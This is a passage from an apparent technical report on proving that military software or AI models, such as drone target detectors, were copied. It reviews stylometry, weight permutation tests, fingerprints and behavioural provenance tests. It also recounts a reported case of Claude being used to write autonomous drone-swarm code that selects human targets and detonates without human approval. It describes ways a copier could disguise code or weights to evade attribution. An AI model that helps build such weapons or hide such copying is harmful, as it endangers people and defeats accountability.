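Compilation removes layout and some names, but some of the programmer's style remains. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2018) reports 96 percent accuracy in identifying the programmer of a compiled program from 100 candidates, and 83 percent from 600. With 100 candidates, accuracy fell to 88 percent when the researchers obfuscated the programs and to 72 percent when they stripped out function names and other symbols.

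Deliberate disguise makes recognition even less reliable. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) notes earlier findings that people can defeat recognition by hiding their own style or imitating another's. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck automatically rewrote programs without changing what they did, which cut the accuracy of two recognition methods from over 88 percent to 1 percent. They could also make one programmer's code pass for another's. A copier could use this to frame someone, much as the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware planted signs of North Korean authorship.

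Even on undisguised code, the method would probably be less accurate for military software than it was in these tests. Each test program had a single author, who was always among the candidates. Teams write military software, and an accuser is unlikely to have code samples from each member of a secret foreign team.

### What AI coding changes

Much new code now comes from AI models, which weakens style as evidence of who wrote it. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes a classifier that identified, with up to 95 percent accuracy, which of several language models had written a C program. But anyone can use the same model, so identifying it narrows the list of suspects very little. Editing the code may also make the classifier less reliable. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) found that deliberate rewriting weakened similar attribution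 for text summaries, but did not test code.

AI also creates a new innocent explanation for matching code. Two teams that ask the same model for the same routine may get similar code, possibly including the same unusual constant. Before treating such a constant as evidence of copying, examiners could give the same request to common coding models many times and count how often the constant appears.

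Copying from a captured program is becoming easier too. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. Games suit this work because the AI can compile its attempt and check it against the original. The same method should work on a drone's control program if the captors can read it. They could then have the AI rewrite the result in another programming language, with new names and a new structure.

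A comparison tool might classify a thorough rewrite as an independent program. Fan and colleagues did not test AI rewrites, but HermesSim's score of 0.70 on the contest programs gives some idea of how much weaker the evidence could become. Some traces might survive, since an AI told to preserve a program's behaviour may also preserve its bugs and any strange constants whose purpose it cannot determine. Rebuilt source code also weakens the kind of inference Kaspersky made about Coruna, because consistent additions in a later version would no longer be such good evidence that its makers had the original source.

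On the other hand, the companies that run AI models may have records of the code being written. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team in Russia that used the company's Claude model to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software was meant to coordinate the drones, choose targets (including people), and order detonation without human approval. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, with separate "enemy" and "friendly" classes, and loaded some of the low-level code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any of the software reached a drone in the field.

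Anthropic used the activity to link nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. It judged that the members were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, "not a Russian state entity". They claimed funding from the defence ministry and two other state programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Comparing binaries could not have revealed this much about who wrote the code, though the state's role remains unclear. If the same code turned up in a wreck, investigators could ask Anthropic to compare it with whatever records it had kept.

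Such records can also help show how a copy was obtained. In another case, Anthropic found that suspected Russian state hackers had stolen a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the system. If parts of that kit later appeared in a Russian drone, the records would link the copied code to that theft.

Access to such evidence depends on the company, and careful users can avoid leaving much of it. In a case about virus research, one account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software used Claude alongside another model that ran on an internal network, so no outside provider would have records of what that model wrote.

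## Comparing weights

Examiners who have extracted a suspect model's weights can compare them directly with the original's. Subtracting one set of weights from the other often reveals a careless copy, but it can also make two models that behave identically look unrelated.

### Why subtraction can fail

A network's hidden units compute intermediate values between its input and its output. Suppose a small network has one input and three hidden units. The units multiply the input by 2, −1 and 5 respectively, and replace any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the three results by 4, 3 and 1 and adds the products. For an input of 1, the hidden units hold 2, 0 and 5, so the output is 8 + 0 + 5 = 13.

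Moving the third unit to the front changes the first set of weights to 5, 2 and −1 and the second to 1, 4 and 3. The output is still 5 + 8 + 0 = 13. The two versions agree for every other input too, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. Yet the files look quite different, with a cosine similarity of only 0.39. This measure is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and near 0 for long unrelated lists.

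Three units have six possible orders, and a layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹. Ordinary copying and fine-tuning preserve the order, but a thief can change it in seconds.

### The permutation test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this nuisance into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the examiner tries to reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights. If so, the order of units in each model is arbitrary, and unit 17 in the accuser's model is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the suspect's model than unit 40. In a derived model, unit 17 normally keeps its original position.

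The examiner chooses a test statistic, a number that rises as two sets of weights become more alike, such as the distance between them with a minus sign. The examiner then makes T copies of the accuser's model, puts the hidden units of each copy in a new random order, and computes the statistic between each copy and the suspect. If k of the shuffled copies resemble the suspect at least as closely as the unshuffled model does, then

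p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

Suppose a thief has fine-tuned the three-unit network slightly, to 2.1, −0.9 and 5.2 in the first set of weights and 3.9, 3.1 and 1 in the second. The squared differences from the original add up to 0.08. With the original's units in any of the other five orders, the sum is between 19.7 and 81.7. The original order fits best, but with only six possible orders, it would fit best by luck one time in six.

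The p-value is exact if the accuser's model meets two conditions. Its random initialization must have made every order of the same starting values equally probable across the hidden units, and reordering the units before training must have led to the same result as reordering them afterwards. Each shuffled copy is then as likely an outcome of the accuser's training as the real model, and the examiner can produce it without training anything. If the suspect is independent, the real model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of T + 1 models.

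The usual training methods meet these conditions. A program that trained unit 1 faster than unit 2 because of their positions would violate them. The simple version of the proof does not hold for dropout, which switches off random units during training, but the paper extends the proof to cover it.

The test requires no assumptions about how the suspect's makers trained their model, which is useful when they are a hostile army. It also remains valid if both sides trained on the same images. But the models' random starting weights must be independent. Training programs generate random numbers from a seed, which YOLOv5's program sets to 0 by default. Two armies that trained the same architecture from scratch with the default settings could therefore start with identical weights, and their models would fail the test even though neither army had copied anything. Examiners can check for this by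 generating the default starting weights themselves.

### Getting below 0.01

With 99 shuffles, even a perfect copy has a p-value of 0.01, because the real order can rank no higher than first out of 100. This is weak evidence for accusing a state, since an examiner who tested 100 unrelated models would expect one to score that low by chance. More shuffles would help, but each one requires another comparison of the whole model.

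Zhu and colleagues avoid shuffling by working out which units belong together. In each layer, they measure the cosine similarity between every unit of one model and every unit of the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For independent models, every pairing is equally probable. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows this pattern:

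r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. A standard formula converts r into a p-value. In a layer of 64 units, even a moderate r of 0.5 has a p-value of about 1 in 77,000.

The layers' p-values can then be combined, because under the null hypothesis the order of units in one layer is unrelated to the order in the next. Fisher's method adds the natural logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. Four layers with p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.000012. With 32 layers, the combined p-value for a derived model can fall below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store at full precision. A p-value that small rules out chance, but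 the match could still be due to a common ancestor or a mislabelled file.

The researchers tested 21 public language models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B and descend from six separate random starts. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 independent. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. One of the derived models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (fragments of words), 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2 was trained on. By contrast, four independent models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.98 when compared with Llama 2.

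The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

The check most relevant to rival armies with similar data compared two models that the researchers trained themselves. The models had the same architecture, training method and data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the tests described so far gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so similar training alone did not look like copying. Both runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, which is very little training for a language model.

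### When the units may be out of order

A thief can defeat the permutation test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The p-value remains valid, but it will probably be too high to suggest copying. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test, which compares the activity of the units.

In Llama models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. One controls how far a gate opens, and the other supplies the value that passes through it. A thief who reorders the units has to move both sets together, or the model stops working properly. The examiner runs the same texts through both models, pairs their units by gate activity, and then pairs them again by the values. The two pairings agree if the models are related, however the thief has shuffled the units, but agree only by chance if the models are independent.

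Nobody has proved that this test gives exact p-values, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for independent pairs should be. The results for the related pairs were all at or below the limit of computer arithmetic. The test also works when the models have different architectures. For networks without gates, the researchers trained a gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model, then compared the imitations. The test then gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

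The test can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning layers and units from the larger Llama 3.1-8B and then training what remained. The researchers compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller model's 28 and counted values below 0.0001 as matches. At that threshold, the chance of any false match across all 896 comparisons should be less than one in ten. The matches indicated which blocks Meta had kept. Within the first block, the 8,192 remaining hidden units were spread across the original 14,336. A similar comparison showed that StripedHyena, a model with an unusual architecture, shared some components with Mistral-7B. Investigators could use the same approach if they suspected that an army had taken only the image-processing layers of a detector and built the rest itself.

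**These tests count a distilled model as independent.** They treat only the starting weights as random, so they also count a model trained from scratch on stolen images or with stolen code as independent. A large p-value therefore does not show that the accused copied nothing.

The label "distilled" can mislead, because developers often start a student model from existing weights. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) correctly classifies three "distilled" DeepSeek models as related to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights they started from. The students' teacher was DeepSeek's R1, so the result does not show that weights can reveal distillation.

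### Fingerprints that ignore the order

Another approach is to calculate a fingerprint that stays the same when someone reorders the units. If the fingerprint is based on products of weights, it also stays the same when someone doubles one weight and halves the next.

A more elaborate version of this trick works on language models. Their attention layers use two tables of weights, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, to work out which words in a text are relevant to one another. Only the product of the two matrices affects the result, so a thief can multiply one by almost any matrix and cancel the effect in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the singular values of QKᵀ, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in its main directions, and the eigenvalues of QᵀK, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it does not turn. Reordering changes neither set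 of numbers, and the thief's multiplications cancel out. Unlike the toy model's product, 12, these products can help identify a copy, because the matrices have thousands of rows and their products differ greatly between models with similar abilities.

SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, scales them, and adds up the absolute differences between two models. Llama 2 7B and its official chat version were 0.82 apart. The largest distance between related models in the main test was 21, for a Qwen model with extensive further training on program code. The smallest distance between unrelated models was 34.5. The researchers set their threshold at 24 after seeing this gap, so perfect separation on these models is weak evidence of the error rate on new ones.

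HuRef, an earlier method from 2024, compares models in two ways, which *AttnDiff* (2026) describes in detail. The first lists all of each model's weights and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, but this fails if a thief has reordered the units. The second combines the weight matrices with the model's internal representations of selected tokens so that the effect of reordering cancels out. Zhang and colleagues point out that a dishonest accuser could choose tokens that make two unrelated models look alike. Their own method uses no inputs, so an accuser has no tokens to choose.

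*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both HuRef measures on seven families of language models. The direct measure averaged 0.906 for related pairs and 0.034 for unrelated pairs, while the reordering-proof measure averaged 0.933 for related pairs and 0.003 for unrelated pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, neither measure produced a false match, but both missed some related pairs, which included compressed and otherwise modified models.

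These scores depend heavily on how they are calculated. For Llama 2 and a fine-tuned version called WizardMath, Tang and colleagues report a direct HuRef similarity of 0.9996. Zhang and colleagues, citing an earlier paper, give 0.0250 for the same pair. The pair would therefore be judged near-identical by the first score but unrelated by the second. The two calculations may have covered different weights or lined them up differently. An accuser should therefore publish the comparison program along with the score, and preferably finalize it before opening the suspect's file.

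### Fingerprints from internal activity

Some methods compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same input. These methods can handle layers of different sizes, but models that learn similar tasks can develop similar internal activity without copying. Comparing weights largely avoids this problem.

Tang and colleagues measured the similarity of seven unrelated language models using centred kernel alignment, a common measure that can be badly biased when a model has many more internal values than there are test inputs. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and correcting the bias reduced this to 0.001. Even with the correction, the seven trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, while the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46. Training had apparently made the models more alike, and it could well do the same to two detectors trained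 on pictures of the same tanks.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare two models using a technique from brain imaging. They feed ten texts to both models and find 64 groups of units in each that tend to be active together. They then correlate the activity of every group in one model with that of every group in the other, average each correlation over the texts, and report the highest average. Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored 0.95, while two independently trained models with the same architecture scored 0.30 and 0.21 against the chat version.

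The paper treats scores above 0.5 as strong evidence of a common origin, but it defines origin loosely enough to count different sizes and generations of the Qwen family as related. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 against the 3-billion-weight version and 0.58 against the older Qwen1.5-7B, so a score above 0.5 may reflect a shared developer and training recipe rather than shared weights. The score is also the highest of 4,096 correlations, so chance alone will push it up.

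Tang and colleagues' trajectory method, TrFP, is meant to avoid the problem of similar activity by measuring how the activity changes from layer to layer. For each of 200 texts, it records how much each layer alters its input relative to the input's size, how that amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activity has moved from its starting point. All three are lengths or ratios of lengths, so the order of the units does not matter. The method then scales the numbers and computes the cosine similarity between the two models.

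Related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248. With a threshold of 0.5, the method classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. The related pairs included fine-tuned, quantized and merged models. All the models came from seven families, so the 672 unrelated pairs are repeated comparisons between 21 pairs of families. This is a promising result from a small sample, but unlike the permutation test's result, it has no p-value.

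### When both models descend from a public one

All these methods would probably flag two armies that had independently fine-tuned the same public detector. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish a common ancestor from direct descent.

To separate the two cases, the examiner removes what the public model contributed. If W₀ stands for the public weights, A for the accuser's and B for the suspect's, the examiner compares the changes A − W₀ and B − W₀:

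cosine = Σ (A − W₀)(B − W₀) / (|A − W₀| × |B − W₀|)

The sum runs over all the weights, and the bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table gives an example with four weights and two suspects, B and C.

| | Weights | Change from W₀ | Cosine with the accuser's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model W₀ | 3, 4, −2, 1 | none | |
| Accuser A | 3.2, 4.1, −2.2, 1 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, 0 | |
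| Suspect B | 3.2, 4.2, −2.1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0 | 0.89 |
| Suspect C | 3.1, 3.8, −2, 1.2 | 0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0 |

If the examiner compared the complete weights instead, both suspects' weights would have a cosine similarity above 0.998 with the accuser's, so the comparison would barely distinguish C from B. If someone has reordered a suspect's units, the examiner can restore their order by matching them to the units of W₀ before comparing the weights.

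A high cosine may still have an innocent explanation. If two armies independently fine-tuned the public toy model to output 13, they would reach the same weights, and the cosine of their changes would be 1. A real detector can solve the same task in many ways, so complete agreement is very unlikely, but we should expect some agreement when the pictures are similar.

Innocent and stolen weights can produce similar cosines. Suppose each army's change consists of a part that both share, because their images are similar, and an unrelated private part twice as long. The cosine between the two changes is then 0.2. If a thief instead starts from the accuser's weights and adds unrelated changes as large as the accuser's, the cosine is 0.71. If the added changes are three times as large as the accuser's, the cosine falls to 0.32, which is not much above the innocent case.

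Dividing the same sum by |A − W₀|² instead gives the share of the accuser's private change present in the suspect. This share is 0.2 for the innocent army and 1 for the thief in both cases, because adding unrelated changes does not remove the old ones. Real training might partly undo the accuser's changes, so a real thief's share could be below 1. Examiners should report both numbers.

The accuser also needs to know what scores training produces without copying. Shuffling cannot provide an exact p-value because both models inherited their units from W₀. Unit 17 has the same function in each, and similar images may change it in similar ways. The accuser should instead fine-tune W₀ many times, using different seeds and separately collected pictures of the same targets, and compare the resulting models. If these controls score between 0.1 and 0.3 and the suspect scores 0.8, similar training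 is a poor explanation for the suspect's score, but if they reach 0.7, that score is only weak evidence of copying. *Witness Overlap* found weakly related changes in language models, which is encouraging, but the accuser should measure this for its own detector.

The comparison also depends on choosing the right public ancestor. Suppose both armies downloaded a version of YOLO that a hobbyist had fine-tuned on aerial photographs. If the examiner used the original YOLO weights as W₀, the hobbyist's changes would appear in both models' differences from W₀ and look like stolen private work. Examiners should therefore search public collections for closer ancestors, including models since withdrawn.

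The last layer of a detector is worth comparing separately. Its size depends on the number of object categories, so an army that replaces COCO's 80 categories with a different number of its own usually has to start this layer from new random values. Two armies that downloaded the same model may therefore have started their last layers from different values. If the examiner has ruled out a shared default seed, a close weight-by-weight match in this layer would be harder to explain without copying than a match in earlier layers.

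### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the Chinese company Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE language model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said that it trained Pangu from scratch. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argue that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it turned Qwen into a larger model with several specialised sub-networks, or experts, and trained it further.

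For their main statistic, the accusers compute the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four curves per model, with one point per layer. They rescale the curves and correlate each with the matching curve from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

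Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025. It said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that the developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

This kind of correlation can be high even for unrelated models, so a value of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it may seem. The statistic reduces millions of weights to a single number per matrix, which discards most of the detail that would identify a copy. Curves that merely rise together also correlate strongly. For example, spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one model and 2, 3, 5 and 7 in another have a correlation of 0.99. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar spreads, so a few dozen points on a curve provide much less evidence than a few dozen independent measurements.

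The choice of comparison models was also weak. Apart from Pangu, they came from the Qwen and Llama families and one other project, which leaves few examples of models that unrelated developers built with similar architectures and training settings. Yoon and colleagues say that the curves reflect architecture as well as training history. They showed that models with a known common origin, including a Qwen model made by upcycling, have similar curves. This shows that the method can detect related models, but not how often it would wrongly flag unrelated ones.

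The result justified further investigation. Both sets of weights were public, so anyone could pair the hidden units in Pangu's experts with those in Qwen's corresponding layers. If Pangu had been upcycled from Qwen, the units would probably line up in order, which similar design choices would not cause in independently initialized models. Huawei could also have answered the charge more fully by releasing early checkpoints and training logs.

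### What carries over to vision models

Researchers developed all the methods above on language models. Work on image models has mostly addressed the easier question of which model in a given set is most likely the "parent" from which another was fine-tuned. Runpeng Yu and Xinchao Wang introduced this task as "neural lineage detection" at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024. One of their methods adds an approximation of fine-tuning to a measure of similarity, and the other trains a separate network to recognise parent and child models. Both beat simpler comparisons on several kinds of vision model and could sometimes trace a model to its parent's parent. An accusation of theft, however, depends on the harder question of whether the real parent is in the set at all.

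The permutation test should transfer best, because its proof relies on interchangeable units and not on language. In a convolutional detector such as YOLOv5, the units are channels, each of which records where a certain visual pattern appears in the image. A developer can reorder a layer's channels and adjust the next layer to match. Many detectors have shortcuts that add one layer's channels to another's. Those layers must keep the same channel order, so an examiner would have to shuffle them together and could not treat their p-values as independent.

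Pairing units by cosine similarity is useful in practice for weapons, because the similarity is unaffected by any positive scaling factors that compilers fold into a channel's weights. A direct copy should still be easy to recognise even after its weights are rounded to 8 bits.

Most of the fingerprints would need more work before they could be used on object detectors. SELF requires query and key matrices, which DETR-type detectors have but YOLOv5 does not. TrFP subtracts each layer's input from its output, which is impossible in detector layers that change the size of the image grid or the number of channels. FNF's groups of active units would be easier to adapt, but models trained on similar pictures might have similar groups.

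Small detectors are cheap to train, so an accuser could train dozens from separate random starts and dozens more from the same public weights, then measure how often each comparison method wrongly reports a copy. Few developers of large language models could afford to do the same.

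## Comparing behaviour

Examiners who cannot read a suspect model's weights can often still run it. They may have a compiled file, recovered from a wreck, that runs on a matching Jetson, or access to a rival's language model over the internet. They can then give the suspect model and the accuser's model the same inputs and compare the outputs, even if the two have different architectures. But models that learned the same task or trained on similar data also produce matching outputs without copying, so examiners need to know how much agreement to expect between models developed independently.

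### Counting agreements

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares two models using only their answers. The examiner gives both models the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and records the next token from each. Openings like "To be or not to" are useless because almost any model would complete them the same way. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two models choose the same token.

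The examiner then measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which have similar abilities but are not its ancestors. Suppose the suspect agrees with the accuser's model on 50 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45 percent. A z-test, the standard test for comparing two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.00005, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance from the choice of prompts.

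With ten controls, the examiner makes ten such comparisons, and each adds to the chance of a false positive. The Holm-Bonferroni method corrects for this by setting stricter limits for smaller p-values. The smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The examiner classes the model as derived only if all ten p-values meet their limits.

A low p-value here shows that the suspect model agrees more with the accuser's model than with these particular controls, but not why. Using more prompts can increase the share of wrong findings. On the larger of two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall (the share of derived models that the test found) from 56 to 77 percent but lowered precision (the share of its findings that were correct) from 95 to 92 percent. The extra prompts made the test sensitive to slight similarities that had causes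 other than derivation.

The two benchmarks contain over 600 public language models. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall 80 to 90 percent. These results depend on having enough suitable controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen ones, precision on the larger benchmark fell below 10 percent.

### When real copies are rare

If a method with 90 percent precision on a benchmark were used to search foreign military models, more than one accusation in ten could be false, because very few of those models might be copies. The larger benchmark had 383 derived models and only 148 independent ones.

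The test's reported recall of 82 percent on this benchmark implies that it found about 314 of the derived models, and its precision of 90 percent implies that it also made about 35 wrong findings. Some of these probably named the wrong parent for a model that did have one. If all 35 concerned independent models, the test wrongly flagged 24 percent of all the independent models.

Suppose an intelligence agency applies the test to 1,000 foreign models, of which ten are copies. It would find about eight of the copies and wrongly flag up to 234 other models. The figure of 234 is a worst case, partly because the test could match a model to any of 57 candidate parents, while an accuser cares only about matches to its own model. If the false matches were spread evenly over the candidates, about four would point to the accuser's model, which is still one false accusation for every two copies found.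 The spread would probably be uneven, because false matches are most likely between models with similar data and purposes, such as two armies' target recognisers.

Precision was close to 100 percent when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance. But they picked most of the false parents at random, and a random model is easier to rule out than one an accuser has reason to suspect. A match in behaviour is therefore a poor basis for an accusation, though it is a good reason to examine a model more closely.

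### Innocent agreement

In the larger benchmark, separately trained models agreed on 33 percent of prompts on average, and the most similar pairs on 64 percent. The two Pythia models that this test wrongly linked agreed on 79.8 percent. One of them agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on only 77.1 percent, so any threshold low enough to identify the real descendant would also have linked the independent model.

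Separately trained models often make the same mistakes, so shared mistakes do not by themselves show copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models both answered wrongly, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but 97.5 percent of pairs did so more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially tempting.

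Image models behave similarly. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two recognisers that are each right on 90 percent of images would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 94 percent, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. That could easily happen without copying. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers while changing the architecture, the random start, the order of the data or some other setting, and κ was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Training data seems to matter more than architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two different architectures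 trained on the same images shared more errors than one architecture trained on two different image sets.

Much of this agreement comes from the choice of test images. Meding and colleagues compared 11 very different models and found that 46 percent of the images were so easy that practically all the models got them right, and 11.5 percent were so hard that practically all got them wrong. Without these images, κ fell close to zero for many pairs. Examiners should therefore use images on which independently developed models disagree. The same approach works for text. Nikolić and colleagues selected prompts on which models tended to differ, which reduced agreement between the most similar pair from 64 to 16 percent and the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to 500.

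Discarding the images on which a group of models agrees will lower agreement within that group, but not necessarily its agreement with a new model. Examiners should therefore use one group of control models to choose the images and a separate group to measure innocent agreement.

### The order of the training examples

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes a test that similar training data cannot skew. The test works because developers normally shuffle their training data and language models remember examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones.

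The accuser takes excerpts from its own training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the accuser adjusts each score using an unrelated reference model. The accuser then computes Spearman's rank correlation between the adjusted scores and the excerpts' positions in its randomly shuffled training order. An independent model may have trained on the same texts, but the accuser's shuffle had no influence on it, so any correlation is due to chance. The p-value is exact, as in the permutation test for weights.

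Even for real copies, the correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. A correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of about 0.26 with 1,000 excerpts and about 10⁻¹⁰ with 100,000. The paper's tests used 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each for Pythia models and one to five million for OLMo, another family of research models, according to its appendix.

The test gave p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The three clearest failures had lost much of their original ability to predict text. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model was mislabelled, since it matched the order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

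The test is inexpensive. The researchers estimated that 64 million tokens, typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, would cost about $179 on a commercial service at May 2025 prices. The test can also work if the service returns text without probabilities. With three million excerpts and one sampled answer for each, it gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

Unlike a similarity score, this test can show who copied whom. If the accuser had built its model from the suspect's, the order in which the accuser later shuffled its training data could not have affected the suspect's model. The test can also rule out a common ancestor as the explanation if the accuser uses only the order from its own private fine-tuning. But the accuser needs a dated record of that order, since it could otherwise invent one that fits the suspect's model.

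Examiners will sometimes have only text that a hidden model wrote, such as intercepted staff papers. One version of the test counts phrases shared with different parts of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last stage of the accuser's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. This worked with 320 tokens from a very small, unmodified model, but it lost its statistical power once the copier fine-tuned the model on 1 percent as much data as the original training used.

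All these experiments used language models. For a drone's detector, the accuser could measure the suspect model's error on each private training image instead of the probability it assigns to a text. The evidence would probably be weaker, because a private collection may hold only a few thousand images. A correlation of 0.02 across 5,000 images, for example, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Developers also usually train a detector on the same images many times, in a new order each time. The test may still work, because in a small language model trained for ten passes over its data, the data order in the last four or five passes was generally still detectable. The accuser could combine the p-values from several passes, since each shuffle is independent.

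### Specially altered images

Examiners can also compare how image models respond to slightly altered images. An ordinary photograph of a tank is little help in telling models apart, because any good model will identify the tank. Slight changes to the pixels can move the photograph close to the boundary where a model switches to another answer. The exact position of that boundary varies between separately trained models, but a copy tends to keep the original's.

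*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares models using pairs of images, each a normal photograph and an altered version of it. It measures how far a model's answer changes within each pair and lists the changes. In the paper's illustration, one model has changes of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, a related model 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and an unrelated model 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The cosine similarity with the first list is 0.998 for the related model and 0.64 for the unrelated one. The method can compare models that have different sets of categories, because it measures changes only between answers from the same model.

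The researchers tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs of related image classifiers and counted a success if a pair scored higher than all 71 of its unrelated comparison pairs. It succeeded for 132 pairs, or 91.7 percent, including all 12 with models rounded to 8 bits. The 12 failures all involved distillation, in which a model of a different architecture was trained on the original's outputs. ModelDiff worked much less well with normal photographs alone than with the mixed input pairs. It cannot show which model came first.

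These classifiers were small enough to run on phones, so the results are more relevant to drones than most work on language models is. Li and colleagues also ran the method on 35 compiled models from Android apps. Models with "MobileNet" in their names grouped together, as expected, but nobody knew the models' true origins, so the test could not establish an error rate.

Detectors are harder to compare because they report several objects and their positions. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces each answer to a list of the object types present. It alters ten images until a classifier built on the protected model's image-processing layers reports the same object types for all ten, while independently trained models still give varied answers. If a suspect detector also gives similar answers across the group, it is probably a copy. The full test uses ten such groups.

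Across three datasets, the method's AUC for modified copies of a detector was 0.84 to 0.94. At 0.84, an independent model would score higher than a copy about one time in six. Each test used 50 independent models, too few to establish the very low false-match rate that an accusation against a state requires. Even if none of the 50 had matched, the true false-match rate could have been as high as 6 percent.

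As with HuRef's tokens, a dishonest accuser could choose altered images on which an innocent suspect model happens to match the accuser's. *FIT-Print* (2025) deals with such false ownership claims. A simple precaution is to create the images and publish their hash before anyone runs the suspect model.

### Testing a captured target recogniser

If examiners have a working compiled detector from a captured drone, they should first compile the accuser's model in the same way, because rounding during compilation can change answers near a decision boundary. They should also record the detector's raw output, including low-confidence detections that the drone's other software would discard. They could count two detections as agreeing if the object types match and the boxes overlap by at least half.

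The most useful ordinary images would be difficult ones, such as half-hidden vehicles, decoys and unusual camera angles, provided that the control models classify them differently from one another. Examiners can also use altered images and any private training images with wrong labels. If the accuser's staff consistently labelled one type of tractor as a rocket launcher, and the suspect model makes the same mistake while the controls do not, its makers may have had access to the private labels. Images that the accuser planted for this purpose before the theft could be even stronger evidence.

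As with weights, the accuser can train its own controls, with one group for each explanation.

| How to train the controls | Explanation they represent |
|---|---|
| From random weights, on separately collected images of the same targets | Independent development |
| From the same public model, on separately collected images | Common ancestor |
| From random weights, on the accuser's private images | Stolen data |
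| From the accuser's weights, with further training and 8-bit rounding | Stolen weights |

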